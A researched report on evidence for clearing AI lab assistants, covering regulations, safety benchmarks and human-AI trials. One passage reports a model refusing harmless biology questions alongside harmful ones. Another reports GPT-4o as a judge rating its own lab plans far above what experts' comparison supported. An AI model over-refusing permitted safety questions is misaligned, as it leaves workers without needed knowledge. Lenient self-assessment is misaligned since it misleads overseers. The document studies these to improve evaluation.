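# What validation evidence should clear an AI assistant for hazardous laboratory use

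## Laboratory hazards, AI assistants and the basic terms of validation

An AI assistant for laboratory work is a software product that answers a worker's questions about a procedure, comments on a written plan or, in some cases, operates equipment. It is built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Few laboratories build their own model. Most rely on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. The maker of the assistant then adds instructions, reference documents, software tools and filters. Evaluation should cover the whole product because that is what the worker uses.

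Clearing an assistant means deciding that it is good enough for a stated use in a particular laboratory. (This is separate from the "clearance" that US regulators give for the sale of certain medical devices.) In an ordinary research laboratory, the employer is responsible for the decision, and in practice the people who already decide whether dangerous work may go ahead make it. They have no settled rule for what evidence to ask for.

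### How hazardous work gets permission now

For chemicals, the main US rule is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) Laboratory Standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450 (2018). It covers work outside production, at a scale one person can handle safely. The employer must write and carry out a Chemical Hygiene Plan, which sets out the procedures, equipment and practices that protect staff from the chemicals in that workplace. A Chemical Hygiene Officer with suitable training or experience gives technical guidance, and the employer must review the plan's effectiveness at least once a year.

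The plan must state when an operation needs approval from the employer, or someone the employer designates, before it starts. The employer decides which operations those are. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, gives work with a potentially explosive chemical as an example. The plan must also include specific measures to make sure that fume hoods and other protective equipment work properly, but the laboratory has no matching duty to check its sources of advice.

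The standard discusses advice in an appendix of non-binding recommendations. Before starting, staff are advised to ask what the hazards are, what the worst outcome could be, how to prevent it, how to protect people from the hazards, and what to do if something goes wrong. The appendix also recommends that they then go over the plan with other chemists, preferably ones who know similar materials and protocols. An AI assistant that reviews plans would do part of those chemists' job. The standard doesn't settle whether it may replace them or only add to their review, because the binding text doesn't mention AI. The last amendment listed on OSHA's page for the rule, *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, dates from March 2012.

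The standard also rests on the assumption that workers know their chemicals. In a supporting statement, OSHA (2025) describes laboratory staff as highly trained people who usually understand the properties and dangers of their chemicals thoroughly. That is probably true of many of them, but it is a less safe assumption about someone who consults an assistant because the material is unfamiliar.

The standard has a further gap that matters for any assistant that deals with fire, because its duty to write a plan is framed around health. It defines a "hazardous chemical" by its danger to health, such as toxicity or skin corrosion, or as a simple asphyxiant. Flammable, explosive and water-reactive materials fall under a separate definition, "physical hazard". Many chemicals meet both definitions, and staff training must cover both kinds of hazard. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) encountered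 this gap after an accident on January 7, 2010, which it describes in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*. A chemical detonated while a graduate student was working with it, and the student lost three fingers, burned both hands and face, and injured an eye. In the recommendations on its page *Texas Tech University Chemistry Lab Explosion*, the CSB called for widely publicizing that laboratories also need effective programs for physical hazards, whatever the intent of the OSHA rule. By the CSB's preliminary count, which the appendix to the standard repeats, 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001 had led to 96 injuries and three deaths.

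A committee reviews work with dangerous organisms. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the standard US manual, is advisory, and its core principle is a risk assessment of each protocol. The manual describes four biosafety levels, with protections increasing from level 1 to level 4. The level depends on what the researcher plans to do as well as on the organism, so the same dangerous agent may need more containment for one procedure than for another.

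Institutions that receive National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding for work on recombinant or synthetic genetic material must follow NIH's guidelines for all such work, according to the agency's page *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. An institutional biosafety committee reviews the projects. For example, minutes from Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2026) show that in January the committee approved one plant-biology registration without changes. It approved another with edits, asking the researcher to expand the summary and correct the host organism entry.

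NIH is now replacing those guidelines. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), open for comment until October 19, would extend oversight to naturally occurring pathogens, toxins and prions. The committee would need at least five members, two of them with no other tie to the institution. Its approvals would last at most three years, and researchers would need new approval before making any change that could affect the original safety assessment. According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), a single member could approve some lower-risk work on the committee's behalf, which the current guidelines forbid. With fewer people reading a plan, any AI advice in it would carry more weight. The draft mentions artificial intelligence once, as a possible means of designing new organisms, but does not mention its use as an adviser.

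British law is stricter by default. Under regulation 6 of *The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002*, an employer may not carry out work that could expose staff to a hazardous substance without first making a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk and acting on it. This applies to all such work, whereas a US employer chooses which operations need prior approval. The employer must also review the assessment at once if there is reason to doubt it or if the work changes significantly. Regulation 6 does not mention AI either, but the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), states that existing law already requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work. HSE plans new guidance for 2026/27. Its position is the clearest official one of the group. A British laboratory knows that it must assess the assistant, but does not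 yet know what a good assessment would contain.

### Three uses, and what an error does in each

Looking up safety data is the most modest use. A worker asks for a flash point or a suitable glove material, and the assistant finds it in a safety data sheet, the supplier's standard document on a chemical's hazards. A wrong answer can hurt someone, but the worker can check it against the sheet. US rules for these sheets are changing, however, and OSHA's *HCS 2024 Compliance date extension notice* (2026) let suppliers follow the old version, the new one or both during the transition. An assistant may therefore have two sheets that classify the same product differently.

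An assistant's review of a work plan is harder to check. The assistant receives a description of an experiment and lists the hazards and precautions that the plan leaves out. The reader can at least see a false statement in that list. But they have no single document to compare the list with, so they will notice a missing hazard only if they already know about it.

When an AI assistant sends instructions to equipment, such as a heater or pump, its mistakes may have physical effects before anyone can notice them. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a test of AI systems that plan and act in laboratories, describes hazards there as frequent, often hard to see (clear glassware, for instance) and typically irreversible in their consequences.

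None of these uses creates a new kind of danger. An algorithm has no physical substance, but it can change how people and machines introduce, control or amplify existing hazards, according to guidance from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health summarized by Lab Manager. The riskier uses already occur in industry. HSE collected about 250 cases of AI in the industries it regulates, and according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*, they include both risk assessment and the control of process plant.

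In all three uses, the worker is honest and the danger is a wrong answer. Deliberate misuse needs different tests, because a correct answer can help someone do harm. An assistant that refuses to discuss toxic gases may hinder a poisoner, but it also fails a technician who needs to know that a reaction produces one. Misuse has its own controls, such as screening DNA orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* discusses the US screening policy, which covers only federally funded science. Validation, as used below, concerns honest mistakes.

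### The terms, on a laboratory balance

Suppose a laboratory buys a balance to weigh out a solid reagent inside a fume hood. The chemists need portions of 50 milligrams or more, with an error of no more than 1%. The balance's *intended use* is this description of what it is for, who uses it, on what material and under what conditions. The laboratory derives from it the requirement that readings fall within 0.5 milligrams of the true mass.

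*Verification* is evidence that the balance meets the requirement. For example, a technician places a certified 50-milligram weight on the pan ten times and writes down the readings. The pass mark, "all ten within 0.5 milligrams", is the *acceptance criterion*. The technician has to fix it before starting, because the balance hasn't been tested if the limit can be raised to 0.7 after a reading turns out to be 0.6 milligrams off.

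*Validation* is evidence that the requirement is met and also that it was the right requirement for the intended use. An error of 0.5 milligrams is 1% of a 50-milligram portion, which is within what the work allows. But the technician should have taken the readings inside the hood, where moving air disturbs the pan, and not on a quiet bench next door. If a chemist starts weighing 10-milligram portions, the same 0.5 milligrams becomes an error of 5%, five times what the work allows. The unchanged balance would still pass verification, but it would no longer be fit for purpose.

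*Change control* requires someone to record, assess and approve every change before it goes into use, such as a move to another hood, new software or the smaller portions. *Revalidation* means repeating all or part of the validation because of such a change or because time has passed. After a move, the technician would repeat the ten readings in the new airflow but would not need to repeat the 1% calculation. NIH's draft includes both ideas without using these terms, since it requires fresh approval for relevant changes and sets a three-year limit.

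(Laboratories also use "verification" in a narrower sense, for a local check that a method somebody else has validated performs on their premises as claimed.)

Comparing an AI assistant to a laboratory balance is useful, but the two differ in a few ways. A technician can buy a certified weight to test a balance, but nobody sells a certified list of every hazard in an experiment, so the reference answer has to come from experts, who may disagree. A language model can also respond differently when given the same plan twice. Finally, the company that provides the underlying foundation model can change it overnight, unless the assistant uses a "pinned" *model version*, which stays the same until the provider retires it.

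### Approving a laboratory and approving a product

*Accreditation* is outside approval of an organization, and is easy to confuse with *marketing authorization*, a regulator's permission to sell a product for a stated use. The Federal Bureau of Prisons, which has its own medical laboratories, defines accreditation as formal recognition that a laboratory meets defined standards. Similarly, eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* sets conditions that a laboratory must meet under US rules to be certified to test human specimens.

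Laboratory accreditation and instrument authorization cannot replace each other, because an accredited laboratory can buy a poor instrument, and an authorized instrument can give bad results if a laboratory uses it carelessly or for another purpose. An assistant that reviews chemists' plans normally has neither kind of approval. Medical-device law does not cover it because it does not diagnose or treat patients, and many research laboratories are not accredited. Both sets of rules are still worth borrowing because they draw on decades of practice in deciding how much evidence a given use needs, but a laboratory that borrows them has to do the regulator's part itself.

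### An assistant that reviews chemists' plans

A chemistry department might use an AI assistant to help with plans for work with flammable and water-reactive materials. A chemist uploads a plan, and the assistant lists hazards and controls that the plan omits. The chemist revises the plan, a safety officer reads it, and both sign it before work begins. The assistant does not approve plans or operate equipment.

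One such plan might use lithium aluminium hydride in tetrahydrofuran, a flammable solvent. The hydride is a solid that reacts violently with water and gives off hydrogen. The chemist has listed goggles, gloves and a fume hood, but left out how to keep moisture out of the flask, which extinguisher to use and how to destroy the leftover reagent. A useful assistant would raise all three omissions. It should also ask about quantity if the chemist has scaled up from an earlier run, since the OSHA appendix singles out scale-up for additional review.

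The assistant might recommend a water extinguisher, which would make the fire worse, or fail to mention the leftover reagent. Both are *critical errors*, outputs that could lead to serious injury, release or fire if a worker followed them. The omission counts because a worker following a list relies partly on it being complete. The assistant might also hide the one important point among thirty generic reminders to wear gloves. This is not itself a critical error, but it can have the same result.

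The two signatures are meant to catch such failures, but how well they do so is uncertain. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as *automation bias*. If the chemist stops looking for hazards once the list arrives, and the safety officer reads the plan with the same list in hand, their two signatures may amount to only one review. So the evidence has to show how well the assistant and the people who sign work together on plans like the department's own. A high score on a general test of hazard knowledge, such as LabSafety Bench, cannot show this by itself.

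## LabSafety Bench: testing what models know about laboratory hazards

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with reference answers, which researchers give to many models to compare their scores. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) presented one about laboratory hazards in *LabSafety Bench* because they worried that researchers suffer from an "illusion of understanding" and overestimate how reliable the models are. The benchmark is an obvious place for a chemistry department to start when deciding whether to clear an assistant, because the questions are already written.

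### How the test works

One part of LabSafety Bench consists of 765 multiple-choice questions aligned with OSHA protocols, 632 of them text only and 133 with an image. The other part consists of 3,128 open-ended tasks based on 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The model has to name the hazards in a scenario in some tasks and predict the consequences of an unsafe action in others.

The open-ended tasks are much closer than multiple-choice questions to what a plan reviewer does. If a chemist forgets to write down how to destroy leftover lithium aluminium hydride, the assistant has to notice the omission without a list of answers to choose from.

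OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the questions, and human experts checked them. GPT-4o then took the test along with the other models. Drafting the questions may have helped its score, since a model tends to write questions it can answer, but it's hard to tell by how much.

A multiple-choice answer only has to be compared with the key, but an open-ended answer needs a judge to decide whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. Many researchers use another language model as the judge, which is cheap but adds that model's errors to the result.

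*LABSHIELD* shows how large those errors might be. It used GPT-4o to score laboratory plans on whether they were workable and safe. GPT-4o gave its own plans 78.4 out of 100, but only 32.9% of them passed a comparison with experts' plans. Plans written by people scored 88.4, and 85.4% passed. The 32.9% is probably too low, because a plan can differ from the experts' and still be right. But the gap for people was only three points, so most of the 45-point gap for GPT-4o seems to come from lenient scoring.

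Zhou and colleagues also gave the test to people, and GPT-4o outperformed them. In a department, however, chemists can open the safety data sheet or ask a colleague, so the relevant comparison is with the review that plans already get there. Outscoring people on an exam shows little about how a model would compare with that review.

### Reading a score of 86.55%

The team tested 19 models: eight proprietary ones, seven language models with downloadable weights and four that also accept images. The results are now out of date. GPT-4o scored 86.55% on the text-only multiple-choice questions. No model scored above 70% on the open-ended hazard identification test, where averages ranged from 70.31% for the most common hazards to 52.91% for improper operation (mistakes a worker might make). The lower figure is more worrying for a plan reviewer, because a competent chemist already knows the common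 hazards.

The 86.55% is worth working through. It means 547 right answers out of 632, and 85 wrong ones. If the questions were a random draw from a large pool of similar questions, the usual 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.8655 × 0.1345 / 632) ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7 percentage points. Another draw from the same pool would then probably have put the score somewhere between 84% and 89%. The margin covers only the luck of the draw. It gives no protection against a pool that has too few questions about water-reactive materials, or that differs in some other way from the department's work.

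A bigger problem is that all 85 errors count the same. One might concern which records to keep after staff training, and another might put water on a hydride fire. Nobody can tell from the percentage how many of the 85 were critical errors. Somebody with the answers in hand could find out by reading them, and for a safety officer that would be time better spent than comparing two models' averages. (How many test cases it takes to rule out a rare critical error is a separate calculation, which belongs with the evidence file.)

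A model can also score well above zero on a multiple-choice test by guessing. *BEAKER* (2026), a benchmark for models meant to run automated chemistry laboratories, includes 300 image questions with two, three or four options each. Random guessing would get 30.42% of them right, and answering "B" every time would get 30.67%. A score of 65% on these questions is therefore about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

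### Where a pass mark would come from

Zhou and colleagues mention "safety thresholds" in their conclusion but don't give a number. No model scored above 70% on hazard identification, but that figure only describes how the models did. The best score in a particular year is unlikely to also be the level at which an assistant becomes safe to use.

The laboratory balance had a meaningful threshold because its limit came from the work it was used for. A department could try to set a threshold the same way for the assistant that reviews its plans. The hydride plan had three omissions. If the assistant catches each omission 70% of the time, independently of the others, it has about a 34% chance of catching all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). At 90% per omission, that chance is 73%, and at 99% it is 97%.

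These numbers are rough, because real misses probably cluster. A model that doesn't recognize the hydride, for example, may miss everything that follows from it. But the numbers do connect a score to a use. The pass mark can't come from the benchmark alone, because it also depends on how carefully people check the plan once they have the assistant. An assistant that catches 70% of what the chemist and the safety officer miss is an improvement if they read the plan as carefully as they did before, but it may make things worse if they relax because the assistant has already looked.

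A department could also base its pass mark on human performance. LABSHIELD includes a baseline from annotators with training in the field, who rated severe hazards too low in 5.5% of cases. Requiring an assistant to do at least as well would be defensible if it replaces a reviewer, but too strict if it only adds a second opinion. The department would still need a separate limit for critical errors, because an assistant can match people on average while making worse mistakes.

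### Longer answers and extra documents

On the open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, initially came out ahead, but its lead disappeared when Zhou and colleagues held the length of the answers constant. The lead probably came from longer answers, since a model that lists thirty hazards has more chances to match those in the reference answer than one that lists ten.

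A department should care about this because long lists make the important points easy to miss, and such a score doesn't account for that. LABSHIELD measures both omissions and extra items. GPT-5.2 found 70.4% of the unsafe factors on the annotators' lists, but only 41.8% of the factors it named were on those lists. Some of the extra ones may have been real hazards that the annotators overlooked. Still, a chemist who gets more false alarms than useful warnings will probably stop reading closely.

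Zhou and colleagues also tried retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the question before the model answers. This often lowered the scores, even though makers of assistants usually add reference documents to make the answers more dependable. Apparently, adding a passage that is slightly off topic can make answers worse than adding none.

The instructions a model receives also affect its score. In LABSHIELD, removing the explicit safety rules from the prompts substantially lowered performance on the safety measures. A foundation model's score can therefore be too high or too low for the assistant built on it, so the department has to test the product it plans to use, with the department's own documents loaded.

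### From choosing an answer to producing one

There appear to be no published LabSafety Bench scores for models released in 2026. The newer evidence comes from other tests, which are harder and mostly concern different uses.

LABSHIELD tests models on laboratory tasks for robots. Its 164 tasks were photographed at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, using cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Each task has one of four safety levels. At the lowest, the robot may proceed by itself, and at the highest, it must refuse. The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. They also took a "semi-open" test that required them to name the unsafe factors, explain the danger and write a plan.

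| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score, semi-open test | Severe hazards rated too low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6 |

The abstract reports an average drop of 32.0% from the multiple-choice questions to the semi-open test, but the unit should be percentage points. Across the models in the main results, the average fell from 70.8 to 38.8, a relative drop of 45%.

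Part of this drop comes from the change of ruler. The multiple-choice figure is a plain share of right answers, whereas the safety score averages ten unlike measures, including the judge's marks and the overlap between two lists. Subtracting one from the other doesn't give a quantity with a clear meaning. But people lost only 4.7 points between the same two scores, so the ruler can't explain most of the gap. (Human annotators also wrote the reference answers, which may have helped the people a little.)

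In the table, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet have identical multiple-choice scores, but their safety scores differ by almost ten points. A department choosing between them on the multiple-choice result alone would have missed that difference.

LABSHIELD shares a weakness with LabSafety Bench, since GPT-5.2 helped generate the tasks and then got the highest safety score in the main results, though it may have been the best model anyway. LABSHIELD also tests models on wrist-camera views of equipment such as fume hoods, while the example assistant only reads text. Its finding that models recognize a right answer much more easily than they produce one probably still applies to the assistant.

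*LabOPBench* (October 2026) tests models from 2026 on laboratory decisions. Only 21 of its items cover experiment safety, and it reports two scores for each model. GPT-5.5 got 42.9% and 50.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 33.3% and 40.5%. With so few items, the margin of error is about 21 points either way, so the scores are too imprecise to rank the two models. They do show that capable recent models still fail many safety items when the test is hard.

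### Knowing a hazard and refusing to discuss it

Some models refuse questions they could answer correctly. *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate problem. Its test has more than 250,000 questions in seven fields, from chemistry to psychology, and distinguishes knowledge that a model should share, such as first aid for a chemical spill, from requests that it should refuse, such as instructions for making a toxin. To avoid the leniency of AI judges, the team scored the knowledge part only on multiple-choice and true/false questions, not open-ended ones.

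Among 24 models, accuracy on the knowledge questions ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 without reasoning to 80% for Gemini 3 Pro. In chemistry, Gemini 3 Pro scored 84% and GPT-5.2 scored 73%.

Grok 4.1 with reasoning refused every harmful biology request but answered only 9% of the biology knowledge questions correctly, probably less than guessing would achieve. It probably refused many harmless questions as well. For a technician who needs to know how a pathogen spreads, a refusal is safer than a wrong answer but no more useful. A single combined "safety" score would hide this, so a department should record refusals separately from errors.

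A benchmark's size can also be misleading. SafeSci's task list shows that about 2,850 of its quarter-million questions, or roughly 1%, concern laboratory safety, and only 400 of those are about chemistry laboratories. Much of the rest of the benchmark covers topics such as protein toxins and drug interactions. A department with flammable and water-reactive materials could also use several thousand questions on flammability, flash points and storage, but most of these test knowledge of a single substance's properties, whereas a plan reviewer has to spot what is missing from a procedure.

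### Successful runs that were unsafe

An assistant that controls equipment can complete a task unsafely. For example, a robot arm can deliver a beaker of acid to the correct place but spill some on the way. *SafeLab*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, therefore scores both whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so without a safety violation at any point.

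The benchmark simulates 64 tasks, such as handling liquids, operating instruments and rearranging glassware, and was used to test five robot-control models. In each of these three areas, the rate of completing tasks safely was more than 30 percentage points below the overall completion rate, a gap that counting only completed tasks would miss.

The same pattern appears outside laboratories. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) covers general robot tasks. On one of its two task sets, the success rates of the better-documented models ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the unsafe share of those successes stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%. Models that succeeded more often therefore completed more tasks both safely and unsafely. The model with the most successes ranked sixth of nine on safety.

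Simulation makes such testing possible without breaking real glassware, but the simulator itself needs checking. The SafeLab team replayed 50 runs on physical equipment, with the robot repeating recorded movements and making no corrections. The simulator's safety classification matched the physical outcome in 43 runs, or 86%, with a margin of error of about ten points. This overall rate doesn't distinguish false alarms, which waste some time, from missed hazards, which could hurt someone. An 86% agreement rate seems good enough for screening models before a physical trial, but it is clearly too low for letting them handle solvents unattended.

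### Contamination, saturation and age

A benchmark loses value after publication because its questions may enter the training data of new models, a problem called contamination. A model can then score well because it has seen the test. Zhu and colleagues consider it almost certain that leading models have trained on PubChem and ChEMBL, two large public databases of chemicals, so questions copied from them are unreliable. To address this, they combined facts from different databases and reworded the questions with more than 15,000 templates.

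Contamination is a subtler problem for safety than for a subject like mathematics, because a model should memorize some of the facts being tested, such as that lithium aluminium hydride reacts violently with water. But a model that has memorized only the answer to a particular question may not recognize the same hazard in a chemist's untidy plan, where the reagent might be abbreviated. LabSafety Bench has been public since 2024, so a high score from a newer model could reflect either kind of memory.

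A model can also improve through legitimate practice. Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B, a small model with downloadable weights, further training on the same types of questions as their test, but excluded the test items. Its overall score rose by 15 points and its chemistry score rose from 56% to 84%, but its biology score fell from 65% to 45%. A microbiology laboratory that looked only at the overall score would have welcomed the new version, even though it did worse on biology.

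A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top, so it no longer separates them. This can happen fast. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. Scores on the multiple-choice part of LabSafety Bench had less room to rise from the start. A model that scored 98% on the text-only questions would make about 13 errors, and some of those might be due to faulty questions.

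Saturation is less of a problem for validation than for research, because a laboratory needs to know whether one assistant is good enough, while researchers want to rank models. A weight check is still useful even though a sound balance passes it every time. Similarly, a saturated test can still serve as a minimum requirement if it covers the errors that matter.

Outdated results are a harder problem. A score applies to one model version on one date. The 86.55% is almost no evidence about an assistant that runs on a different model today, and a better score for a newer model wouldn't establish how well its successor performs. The reference answers can also become outdated, since a question written in 2024 may rely on a classification that the current safety data sheet no longer gives. Some questions never suited every laboratory, because a test aligned with OSHA's rules doesn't test what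 British law requires.

### What a department can use

BEAKER warns against using the test to certify models for autonomous laboratory work or to replace human supervision. That is sensible advice for all of these tests, but it still permits many other uses.

Benchmarks are more useful for rejecting an assistant than for approving one. If an assistant recommends water for a hydride fire in a public test, the department has learned something important for very little money. A correct answer is weaker evidence, since the model may have seen the question before and the next plan will be worded differently.

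A department could first select the LabSafety Bench questions and scenarios on flammable and water-reactive materials. Before the test, a safety officer would mark which wrong answers and omissions count as critical errors. The department would then test the whole assistant, including its instructions and documents, and somebody would read every failure. Most of the value comes from reading the failures, which a published average doesn't show.

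The department would still need its own test cases. Old plans are a good source, especially those in which a reviewer caught something serious, and the department should keep them private so that they stay out of training data. Even then, the test would cover only the assistant's half of the review. Finding out whether chemists who read the assistant's list end up with safer plans would require a trial with chemists.

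## Trials of people working with an assistant

No published trial appears to have studied chemists reviewing plans with an AI assistant, or to have measured laboratory safety with any assistant. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have given people the same cases with and without a model, and from trials of novices at a laboratory bench. It suggests that an assistant's score alone is a poor predictor of how well a person will do with it.

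### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. Between August 21 and October 14, 2024, they recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. For each scenario, participants chose a health service, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

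The team randomly assigned 340 people to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3 and 314 to Command R+. The 301 people in the control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in less than 44.2%. They chose the right service no more often than the control group, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

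The scoring may explain part of the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named matched the doctors' list, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that listed more had more chances to match, as GPT-4o-mini did on LabSafety Bench. But the scoring doesn't explain why people with a model did worse than people with a search engine.

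Tests without human users would not have predicted the result. Bean and colleagues picked 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while its users scored below 20% in the trial. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. A department therefore can't expect a trial with simulated chemists to give the same result as one with its own chemists.

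### Where the conversations lost information

A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, an average of about 69%. So the rate of identifying a relevant condition had already fallen by about 26 percentage points in the conversations, and it fell by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

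Missing facts explain some of the early loss. The team read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That person was advised to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

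The later loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were right, so people did barely better than if they had chosen at random.

A chemist who uploads a written plan will probably omit fewer facts than someone describing a headache, but the plan can still leave out a quantity that its writer considers obvious. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) examines whether models ask key questions before they give advice. A department could test for this by deleting a quantity from an old plan and checking whether the assistant asks for it. Choosing among the assistant's suggestions is a harder problem, especially if the list is long.

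### Physicians with a newer model

The models in the Oxford trial are more than two years old, and its participants had no medical training. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since extended) reports a trial with 101 US physicians and GPT-5.4. Each physician wrote plans for six cases based on real questions from general physicians to specialists: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they chose.

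This time the assistance helped. The physicians wrote better plans with AI than without it, though they still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have outscored both themselves and the model. (The grading was strict: a step that a physician thought too obvious to write down could count as missing.)

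*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from a randomized trial published this year, in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses but physicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, argues that physicians who oversee AI might make care worse where the AI is consistently better than they are. That may be right for written cases, but it is harder to apply to a chemistry department, because the chemist can see the bottle and the fume hood, while the assistant has only the plan.

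### Novices at the laboratory bench

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether a novice could use such knowledge in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this question, led by the research group Active Site.

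The 153 participants came from the Boston area and had little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates. From June 26 to August 22, 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at first, and GPT-5 was added on August 7. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modeled a virology workflow, using non-pathogenic materials. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

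The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters and with models more than doubling it. The trial had far fewer successes than Hong and colleagues expected, because they had planned it around rates of 40.4% and 18.8%.

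A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The trial therefore did not show a large benefit, but it did not rule one out.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026). Models from 2026 do better, so a repeat of the trial might have a different result.

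Between weeks 2 and 8, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped. This result is relevant to anyone planning to judge an assistant by a staff survey.

### Completing a task and staying safe

Hong and colleagues measured whether people completed tasks, how far they got and how long they took, none of which measures safety. A participant could count as a success despite splashing a reagent, or as a failure for stopping when something looked wrong. An assistant that gets novices further might even increase accidents, because they would handle more material.

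A smaller pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also recorded which parts of an experiment participants completed. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), laboratory and field scientists said in interviews that they avoid AI for physical work because a mistake could be expensive or dangerous. The interviews are evidence of their attitudes but don't show how often such mistakes happen.

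Accidents are also too rare for a trial of this size to show whether an assistant changes their rate. If 2% of participants would normally have an accident, a group of 77 would have one or two. A trial would need about 2,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant halved the rate to 1%. No chemistry department can run a trial that large. A department can, however, measure whether a dangerous error gets past the people who sign the plan, which would happen before an accident.

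### Trained people who receive wrong advice

The best recent experiment on automation bias among professionals is a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It ran from June 20 to August 15, 2025, with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

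Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

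The trial had no group without AI, which makes the result harder to interpret. Some of the lost points may come from automation bias, where the errors misled physicians, but others may come from physicians not getting the good advice that the other group had.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw an assistant's advice. The 46 physicians, all working in dermatology, made 736 decisions with an assistant that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% before the advice to 82.6% after it. But in the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (95% interval 51.0% to 78.4%).

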